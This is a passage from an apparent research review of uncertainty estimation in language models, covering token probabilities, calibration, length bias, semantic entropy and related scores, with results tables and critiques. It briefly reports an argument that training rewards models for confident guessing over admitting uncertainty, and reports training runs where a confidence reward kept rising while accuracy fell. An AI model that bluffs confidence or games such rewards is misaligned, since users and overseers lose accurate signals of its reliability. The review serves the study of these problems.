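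The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with these ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair, with signs adjusted so that higher is better. The first four pairs are translations into English, and the last two are translations from English. Dropout means running the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the source sentence.

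| Score | Sinhala | Nepali | Estonian | Romanian | German | Chinese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-BiRNN (trained on ratings) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Mean log-probability, averaged over dropout runs | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of token log-probabilities | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
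| Mean log-probability | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Average entropy | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| PredEst (trained on ratings) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Attention entropy, best head | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Dropout mean and variance combined | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Dropout variance | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
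| Attention entropy, lowest head | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Attention entropy, average | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The best dropout scores ranked first among the glass-box features, followed by the three scores from a single run and then attention entropy. The single-run scores were within 0.02 of one another on average. Entropy was the best of the three for Sinhala and Nepali, mean log-probability for Estonian and Romanian, and dispersion for German and Chinese. The best attention head did fairly well, but Fomicheva and colleagues needed the human ratings to find it.

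All the methods did poorly on German. The median German translation scored 88.7, so most sentences were good and there was little variation to predict.

Two Estonian sentences show how dispersion can help identify a bad translation when the mean log-probability does not. The translators gave one translation 62 points and the other 1, but their mean log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the much worse translation scored slightly higher. The worse translation's token probabilities varied much more, with high values for common function words and low ones for content words. Over all the Estonian sentences, however, dispersion did slightly worse than the mean log-probability (0.47 compared with 0.49).

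Fomicheva and colleagues also tested whether the mean log-probability falls on unfamiliar material. It differed negligibly between Estonian sentences similar to the training data (−0.440) and the Wikipedia sentences least similar to it (−0.445). When averaged over dropout runs, it fell more, from −0.592 to −0.685.

Better translation systems did not necessarily have more informative probabilities. On 400 Estonian sentences, the standard system had an average rating of 59 and a correlation of 0.48 between mean log-probability and rating. When the same system sampled its tokens, the average rating dropped to 42 but the correlation rose to 0.53. Combining four models gave an average rating of 61 and a correlation of 0.54. These differences in correlation are only suggestive, because the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.40 to 0.55 and includes the correlations of all the other variants.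 In a separate test, training a model for longer left translation quality stable but weakened the link between quality and token probability. Once a model predicts most training examples correctly, it can still reduce its loss by making its probabilities more extreme.

### GPT-4's ratings of chat answers

Huang and colleagues tested much the same features on two chat models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. Each model answered two sets of 80 questions, MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, and GPT-4 rated the answers. GPT-3.5, Auto-J (an open model trained to judge answers) and the chat models themselves also rated the answers for comparison. The table shows Pearson correlations with GPT-4's ratings, averaged over the two sets.

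| Score | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across tokens | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Entropy and variance added together | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5's rating | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Auto-J's rating | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average probability over ten sampled runs | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Average probability over ten system prompts | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Average entropy | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Sequence probability | 0.35 | 0.35 |
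| Variance over ten sampled runs | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Variance over ten system prompts | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attention entropy, lowest head | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Attention entropy, average | 0.12 | 0.13 |

As in the translation study, attention entropy came last among the internal signals. Repeated runs did relatively worse here, but the runs varied the sampling or the prompt instead of using dropout. Sequence probability may be weak partly because Huang and colleagues define it as the product of the token probabilities, which penalizes long answers.

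They conclude that features of the softmax distribution are reliable and outperform both GPT-3.5 and Auto-J, but the evidence is thin. On MT-Bench, token variance for LLaMA2-7B-Chat had a correlation of 0.56. With 80 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.39 to 0.69, which includes Auto-J's 0.50 and GPT-3.5's 0.43. On Vicuna-Bench, GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead, with 0.67 against 0.65. For Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 beat token variance on both sets. The evidence that token variance outperforms attention entropy is stronger, since attention entropy's best result for LLaMA2-7B-Chat on MT-Bench was 0.14, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.35.

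It is also unclear how the winning score is computed, so anyone repeating the study would have to check the code. Huang and colleagues describe the score as the variance of the log-probabilities, but their formula uses the probabilities themselves. The two can behave quite differently. For example, if nine of ten tokens have a probability of 1 and the tenth token's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the variance of the probabilities hardly changes, from 0.088 to 0.090, while the variance of the log-probabilities quadruples, from 1.9 to 7.6.

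GPT-4 may have rated conventional phrasing highly, which would also have helped these scores because such phrasing tends to have high token probabilities. There were no human ratings to check this against.

Huang and colleagues also tried using a reference answer where one exists, either by putting it in the prompt or by subtracting its score from the answer's score. The Pearson correlations changed by −0.005 to +0.038, although they report large improvements.

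### Later tests and larger models

Later studies have confirmed that token probabilities carry some information about quality, though how much varies widely. In Ma and colleagues' test, the effect of model size was inconsistent. The AUROC of entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.69 between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, but fell from 0.67 to 0.64 between the 8- and 70-billion versions of Llama 3. Fadeeva and colleagues obtained AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.56 for GPT-4's biographies in Arabic, whichever score they used, and attribute this to the small number of false claims.

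*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) recommends using probability only to filter out very poor answers, not to choose the best. When the researchers accepted every answer above a log-probability threshold as correct, accuracy improved rapidly as the threshold rose towards −2.5 but fell once it passed −1.0. The recommendation to filter out very poor answers is well supported. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a threshold that is too high will reject correct answers even if the score ranks the answers perfectly.

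A trained classifier can extract more information from token probabilities than a fixed formula does. Liang and colleagues trained one on features of the token distributions from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.93 on three sets of questions. Mean token entropy captured only part of this signal. However, the classifier also had information from 20 extra answers to each question, so the comparison is not quite fair.

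The largest differences between scores come from Dinh and Niehues, who tested sequence probability, average entropy and their own score, which adds up the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens, on translation, summarization and school maths problems. Over 14 combinations of model and data, the averages were 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.22 for entropy and 0.29 for their score. Most of their score's advantage over sequence probability may come from averaging over tokens instead of multiplying, so entropy is the fairer comparison. In a test on single words, where length has no effect, their score narrowly beat the plain token probability, by 0.13 to 0.11 for one translation model and 0.16 to 0.14 for another.

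Their largest model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. On news summaries, all three scores had correlations within 0.01 of zero, although entropy had reached 0.24 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. On the maths problems, entropy reached 0.38 and their own score 0.34, but sequence probability had a correlation of −0.27, so solutions to which the model gave a higher probability tended to have worse ratings. The fault may lie in the ratings, which came from BARTScore. It uses the probability that another, much smaller language model gives to the text, and does not check whether a maths answer is right.

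## Where token probability and quality come apart

Token probabilities measure how predictable a text was to the model that wrote it. Predictability can change without a matching change in quality, because it also depends on the length of the answer, the number of ways to phrase it, popular misconceptions and the model's later training.

### Length

Long answers tend to have low probability, and the usual remedy is to average over the tokens, but this tends to reverse the length effect instead of removing it. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and school maths problems, and fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length. On one set of German-to-English sentences, the slope was 0.45 for sequence probability, meaning that measured uncertainty rose with length. It fell with length when measured by perplexity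 (slope −0.08) or average entropy (−0.11). A likely reason is that the first words of an answer are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short answer.

The fall in perplexity with length is a problem only if quality does not improve with length too. By three automatic measures, translation quality hardly varied with length on most of the data sets. Longer summaries were slightly better. Longer maths solutions had lower perplexity but were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps.

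The proposed correction subtracts the uncertainty that is typical for an answer's length:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (α × length + β)

where α and β come from the fitted line. Suppose a 10-token translation has a perplexity of 1.7 and the line predicts 1.8, while a 40-token translation has 1.5 and the line predicts 1.4. The short one looks riskier before the correction, and the long one afterwards. Fitting this line requires no quality labels. Where quality does depend on length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to labelled examples and use it to put the genuine trend back.

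The scores were evaluated by discarding the most uncertain outputs first and measuring how much the average quality of the rest rose, on a scale where random discarding gets 0 and a perfect order gets 1. With COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the correction added 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for entropy. On the maths problems it added 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for entropy, but nothing for sequence probability, which already penalized long solutions. The maths gains may therefore come mostly from the labels, which show that long solutions are often wrong. On summaries the gains were only 0.01 to 0.03.

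Length can also distort comparisons of uncertainty scores. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight uncertainty methods with seven measures of correctness, on four sets of questions and four models. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that an answer shares with the reference, and its usual version penalizes extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets 1 but "The capital of France is Paris" gets only 0.29, which counts as wrong under the common threshold of 0.5. Sequence probability is also likely to be lower for the longer answer, so the method appears to have detected an error even though both answers are right.

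Santilli and colleagues prove that such shared biases matter more than random mistakes in the labels. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, two scores with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would appear to have 0.71 and 0.64. Both figures are too low, but the better score still comes first. If the mistakes are related to the score, the distortion differs from one score to the next and can change their order. Length is only one possible cause. Rare words, for example, can lower both an answer's probability and its overlap with the reference.

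In the experiments, counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and similarity measures, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness. Human annotators labelled 450 answers and agreed most with the language-model judges. The experiments covered only questions with short, definite answers. Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU with a similarity threshold of 0.5, so answer length may have distorted their AUROCs too. A language-model judge is safer but can also be biased.

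### Several wordings of one answer

A correct answer can have a low sequence probability because the model splits probability among several wordings of it. Suppose a model answering "What is the capital of France?" assigns 0.40 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris" and 0.25 to "The capital of France is Paris". These add up to 0.95 for the right city, but no single answer has a probability above 0.40. If the model assigns 0.60 to one wording of a wrong name on another question, sequence probability ranks that wrong answer above all three right ones. A length correction would not reliably fix this, because the cause is the number of alternative wordings.

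Claim-conditioned probability and Dinh and Niehues' score, both described earlier, add up the probabilities of alternative tokens at a single step, so they can't combine phrasings that differ over several words. A fuller solution is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates this total by sampling 50 answers per question and reducing each to a short standard form. The model's semantic confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer.

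In tests on trivia and maths questions, with models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, the semantic confidence of base models, which have learned only to predict text, was close to their actual accuracy. This held whether the model replied with a single word or a full sentence. The information was therefore present in the probabilities, but spread over many wordings. Recovering it this way takes 50 answers instead of one.

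### Confident errors

If a misconception appears more often in the training text than its correction, a model that predicts text well will give the misconception a high probability. Rescaling or averaging the token probabilities can't reveal this kind of error. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Token probability still did better than guessing on TruthfulQA in Ma and colleagues' test, but some of the wrong answers may have other causes.

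Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model got right every time, then put a distracting introduction before them, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They kept the questions the model now got wrong and measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, that token's margin over the second most likely one, and the agreement in meaning among sampled answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

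When Llama answered trivia questions under two prompts with different introductions, 27 per cent of its confident errors were common to both, compared with 4 per cent for equally large random samples of errors. Certainty about a wrong answer is therefore fairly stable from one prompt to another, but this overlap does not show that confident errors have a special cause.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work and found that models made 9 to 43 per cent of their errors on known answers with high certainty. Methods that reduced errors well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases. A classifier trained on hidden states from such cases did 1 to 5 per cent better than the general methods. The results do not cover popular misconceptions, because the researchers required the model to know the right answer.

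In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This would explain why models answer when they are unsure, but a guess can still have a low token probability. Token probabilities don't reveal confident errors, so finding those requires other evidence, such as a reliable source.

### What training does to calibration

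Developers usually post-train a base model before releasing it. They tune it on examples of instructions and answers, and often add reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that post-training made calibration worse, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026).

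They repeated the comparison with six newer models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows the average gap between the probability of the answer letter and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat format | Gap, base | Gap, post-trained | Gap, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
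| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The gap of 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B suggests that it was nearly always certain, since a model that gave every chosen letter a probability of 1 and was right 58 per cent of the time would have exactly this gap. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a calculation over all four letters, but that would give such a model only 0.21, so the figures appear to cover the chosen letter alone.)

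The chat format also affects P(True), the probability that the model calls a given answer true. On average, P(True) was 0.16 higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration gap by 0.10 without retraining.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions a model's semantic confidence is 70 per cent but only 60 per cent of its answers are right. It could predict its training text better by making every wording of those answers slightly less probable. Long training should make such easy improvements until none are left, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it writes the first token. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements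 remain, but they have only partial proofs for the rest of the argument.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward instead of predicting text. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than a version trained further on human preferences. The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

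According to this theory, instruction tuning should do little harm to calibration, since it too trains the model to predict text. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models were overconfident on MMLU whatever data their developers had used. This result can be consistent with the theory, which applies only to questions that resemble the training data. The suggested remedy, label smoothing, trains the model to give a little probability to every token instead of giving it all to the token in the example. It reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports similar results across languages.

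Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for keeping its probabilities spread out. A model earns the same average reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct reasoning trace or divides it among several correct traces. The reward therefore allows a collapse onto one trace but does not require it, contrary to the claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that every optimal model collapses this way. In the experiments of *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), overconfidence increased as entropy fell. A small bonus for entropy reduced the overconfidence, and a small penalty on entropy increased it.

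Training can also shift a model's overall confidence while leaving the ranking of its answers almost intact. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy hardly changed (from 0.573 to 0.567), nor did AUROC (from 0.711 to 0.704). Relative to a calibrated starting point, average confidence ended 0.05 above accuracy. Most of this gap came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens. The ranking did worsen among the most confident fifth of the answers, where accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800.

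A change in overall confidence is fairly easy to reverse by dividing all the logits by one number, called the temperature. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that returned the model's average entropy to that of the calibrated starting model, which requires no new labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference answers, this reduced the calibration error from 0.247 to 0.057, about the same as the error with a temperature fitted to labelled answers (0.059). Changing the temperature can't in general repair a faulty ranking, and calibrating the starting model still requires labelled answers.

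### Confidence in long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. One way to improve their accuracy is to sample many reasoning traces and take the most common final answer. DeepConf, a method from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses token probabilities to choose which traces get a vote and how much each vote counts. The confidence at one position is

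C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k most probable tokens. A high value means high confidence, because a dominant first token leaves very little probability for the others. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give 3.31, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give only 1.24.

Fu and colleagues average token confidence over sliding windows of 2,048 tokens to catch short stretches where the reasoning broke down. They score each trace by its lowest window average, or by the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages. Another version, tail confidence, uses only the last 2,048 tokens. The table shows some results on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. Its last column uses only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence.

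| Model and competition | One trace | Vote of 512 traces | Vote of the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The headline result is 99.9 per cent on AIME 2025, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so the improvement over the ordinary vote is less than one problem. DeepSeek-8B gained much more on HMMT, but the same filter made GPT-OSS-120B worse there. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to traces that are confident but wrong. Keeping the most confident 90 per cent avoided the loss but gave no gain.

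DeepConf can also save computation by stopping a trace as soon as its window average falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete traces for the same problem. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7 per cent fewer tokens on AIME 2025 than the full vote and reached 97.9 per cent accuracy. Some of that saving comes from a separate rule that ends sampling once 95 per cent of the weighted vote agrees.

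In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested whether the lowest window average provides any information beyond the length of the trace. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model produced 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems, and Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem to control for difficulty.

| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, school problems |
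|---|---|---|
| Shorter trace is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window average, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window average tends to be lower even if its reasoning is just as good. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly eliminate this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly. When Mallappa extended the same traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 on the competition problems, compared with only 0.15 when she shuffled the tokens' confidence values.

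Using confidence to stop traces early did not help either. With half the full compute on the competition problems, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.4 per cent for the best confidence rule. Only 31 competition problems and 96 school problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and many traces were shorter than one window. DeepConf might still add something on the larger models and harder problems that Fu and colleagues used, but their comparison with ordinary voting can't establish this because it doesn't test length alone.

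### Confidence as a reward

If confident answers are more often right, training a model to be more confident might improve it without labelled answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for confidence, including high answer probability, low entropy and agreement with the majority of the model's sampled answers.

The majority reward shows what such training does. If the majority answer has probability p, fully optimizing one round of training changes it to

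p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. With β = 1, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, the correctness of its most probable answer changed in only three cases. In the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference. On a set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer at first worked as well as training on the correct answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

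The form of the decline depended on the reward formula. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, because the product is biased against length. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Training deteriorated more slowly with the majority reward and with self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that training was stable when self-certainty only weighted the updates, but collapsed when the model maximized it directly. The stability might not last in longer training, since He and colleagues found that performance eventually declined in nearly all their settings.

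Such training also makes confidence less useful for detecting errors, because right and wrong answers both end up with probabilities near 1. He et al. found that training on small data sets avoided the collapse. For larger-scale training, they recommend external checks, such as running a program's tests, because these do not depend on the model's confidence.

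## Disagreement across repeated runs

A single run of a model yields one answer and one set of token probabilities. Repeating the run with a small random change shows how stable that answer is. If the answer changes, the model did not firmly favor the first one. A stable answer may still be wrong. Liang and colleagues sort these methods by whether they vary the network's parameters, the sampled tokens or the prompt.

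### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at every step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the network several times on the same input, which is like running that input through several slightly different networks.

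Fomicheva and colleagues did this with their translation models, at the same dropout rate as in training, 0.3. They kept the finished translation fixed and recomputed its mean log-probability in each run. If L₁ to L_N are the values from N runs, then

mean = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

variance = (L₁² + L₂² + … + L_N²) / N − mean²

The variance predicted the translators' ratings much less well than the mean did, because it does not reflect how probable the translation is. Two runs with values of −0.4 and −0.5 have a variance of 0.0025, and so do two runs with −2.0 and −2.1. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in chat models and suspected that their ten runs were too few. In the translation study, however, using more than ten runs improved the results very little.

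The network can also produce a new translation in each run. One Estonian sentence in the study means "Nile perch and kapenta are fished from Lake Tanganyika" (kapenta are small freshwater sardines). The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". Three runs with dropout produced "a silver thread and a penny", "a silver greed and a carpenter" and "a silver bullet and a candle". A fourth, the only version to keep the idea of catching something, had a puzzle "being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin". For another sentence, about a split between internal and external viewpoints, the original translation was good, and two of the four new versions were identical to it. The other two added "however", and one of them also changed "split" to "gap".

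Fomicheva and colleagues turned this disagreement into a score by averaging the similarity between all pairs of translations. Computing the score takes longer than rescoring a fixed translation, because the network has to generate every version. The score can be low just because the source sentence allows several good translations.

Dropout suited these systems because they had learned to translate with parts of the network missing, but most current language models are not trained that way. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that dropout protects against overfitting, which is mainly a danger when a network sees the same examples many times. Developers of large models usually go through their training text only once. The typical dropout rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 for GPT-2, and the developers of LLaMA report none. When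 Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, training without dropout gave better results.

Turning on dropout in a network trained without it might change the answers simply by damaging the network. There is little direct evidence on large models. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) tested 19 small models, none above 355 million parameters, on true-or-false questions. Ten lost accuracy under dropout, and one fell from 73.5 to 49.7 per cent, which is no better than guessing. But the fifth-largest loss was only 4 points, and the study did not test whether disagreement between runs predicted errors.

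An ensemble replaces dropout with several networks, each trained from a different random starting point. This is too expensive for most large language models, but it can separate two causes of uncertainty that look the same in a single network:

entropy of the averaged probabilities = average entropy of each network + disagreement between networks

Suppose two networks are asked to name a desert animal, and both give "camel" and "scorpion" a probability of 0.5. The entropy of their averaged distribution is 0.69 nats, all of which comes from the entropy of the individual networks, because their distributions are identical. Now suppose they are asked for a date, and one gives 1911 a probability of 1 while the other gives 1912 a probability of 1. The entropy of the average is again 0.69 nats, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks, which suggests that the training data did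 not determine the answer.

### Sampling and varied prompts

Since dropout is rarely suitable, most researchers keep the network fixed and sample several answers. This estimates how the model's probabilities add up over whole answers, which are too numerous to list. Sampling adds no information beyond those probabilities.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example that needs some caution. A model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Uncertainty added up over several tokens can't explain the disagreement, because the answer is a single letter. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, as the paper says is typical, three of five draws would give other letters less than once in a million attempts. The two measurements must have used different settings,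 perhaps different temperatures.

Changing the prompt between runs is a broader test than sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. Huang and colleagues drew a random system prompt (the general instructions that precede a question) for each run, and other researchers paraphrase the question. Varying the prompt can expose errors that repeated sampling misses, such as the confident ones that Simhi and colleagues provoked with distracting introductions. But an answer that changes with the prompt may only show that the prompts meant slightly different things.

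### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers often differ in wording but agree in substance. Semantic entropy measures only the disagreement in substance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
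3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the groups sum to one.
4. Take the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. The researchers also generate one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and it is the correctness of this answer that the score should predict.

Suppose a model produces these ten answers when asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics (it was St. Louis):

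| Wording | Times sampled | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 3 | 0.30 | St. Louis |
| It was St. Louis | 2 | 0.15 | St. Louis |
| St. Louis hosted them | 1 | 0.05 | St. Louis |
| Chicago | 2 | 0.20 | Chicago |
| It was Chicago | 1 | 0.10 | Chicago |
| London | 1 | 0.05 | London |

The groups have total probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.85, gives 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06, and the semantic entropy is 0.85. (Farquhar and colleagues first correct each answer's probability for length, which this example omits.)

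When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version of semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each group. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. Without grouping, the six wordings would have an entropy of 1.70, nearly half of which comes from variation in phrasing alone. If all ten answers had named St. Louis, the semantic entropy would be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for a version of P(True) that shows the model its sampled answers. The discrete version, which needs only the generated text, did about as well as the full one.

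They also adapted the method to longer text, using biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims instead of resampling whole sentences, because a new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their job. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and they sampled three new answers to every question. The discrete semantic entropy of these answers detected false claims better than P(True), though the test had only 150 claims.

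The grouping step can wrongly separate compatible answers. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year, 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Newer tests are less favourable. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1, on 539 factual questions that each had a single correct answer. It scored uncertainty measures by how well they ranked answers when the most uncertain were discarded first, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 and average token entropy, which needs only one run, scored 0.593, so sampling brought no benefit on these questions. Liang and colleagues found that semantic entropy, computed from 20 samples, captured most of what a trained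 classifier could learn from the meanings of the answers. Adding token probabilities, hidden states and the outputs of individual network components to that classifier raised its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.04 on two sets of open questions.

### EigenScore

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, instead measures how far apart the answers' hidden states are. For each of K sampled answers, usually ten, it takes the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer. It subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own numbers, then computes the dot product of every pair of vectors. The results fill a K × K table, Σ, and the score is

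EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K) / K

where I is the identity matrix, α is 0.001 and λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. Without the small α, two identical vectors would make the determinant zero and its logarithm infinite.

The determinant of Σ is the squared volume of a box whose edges are the vectors, so it is small when the vectors point in nearly the same direction and the box is almost flat. With two vectors of length 1 and a dot product of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.991 and 0.011, and the score is −1.91. If the dot product is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.201 and 0.801, and the score rises to −0.02.

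On LLaMA-7B, an early open model, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions about a supplied passage, compared with 0.75 for the similarity of the answers' wording. On trivia questions with one- or two-word answers, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore (0.84 to 0.83), perhaps because short answers leave little room for variation in wording. Liang and colleagues found that EigenScore was no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, because the samples had nearly identical hidden states.

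### How many samples

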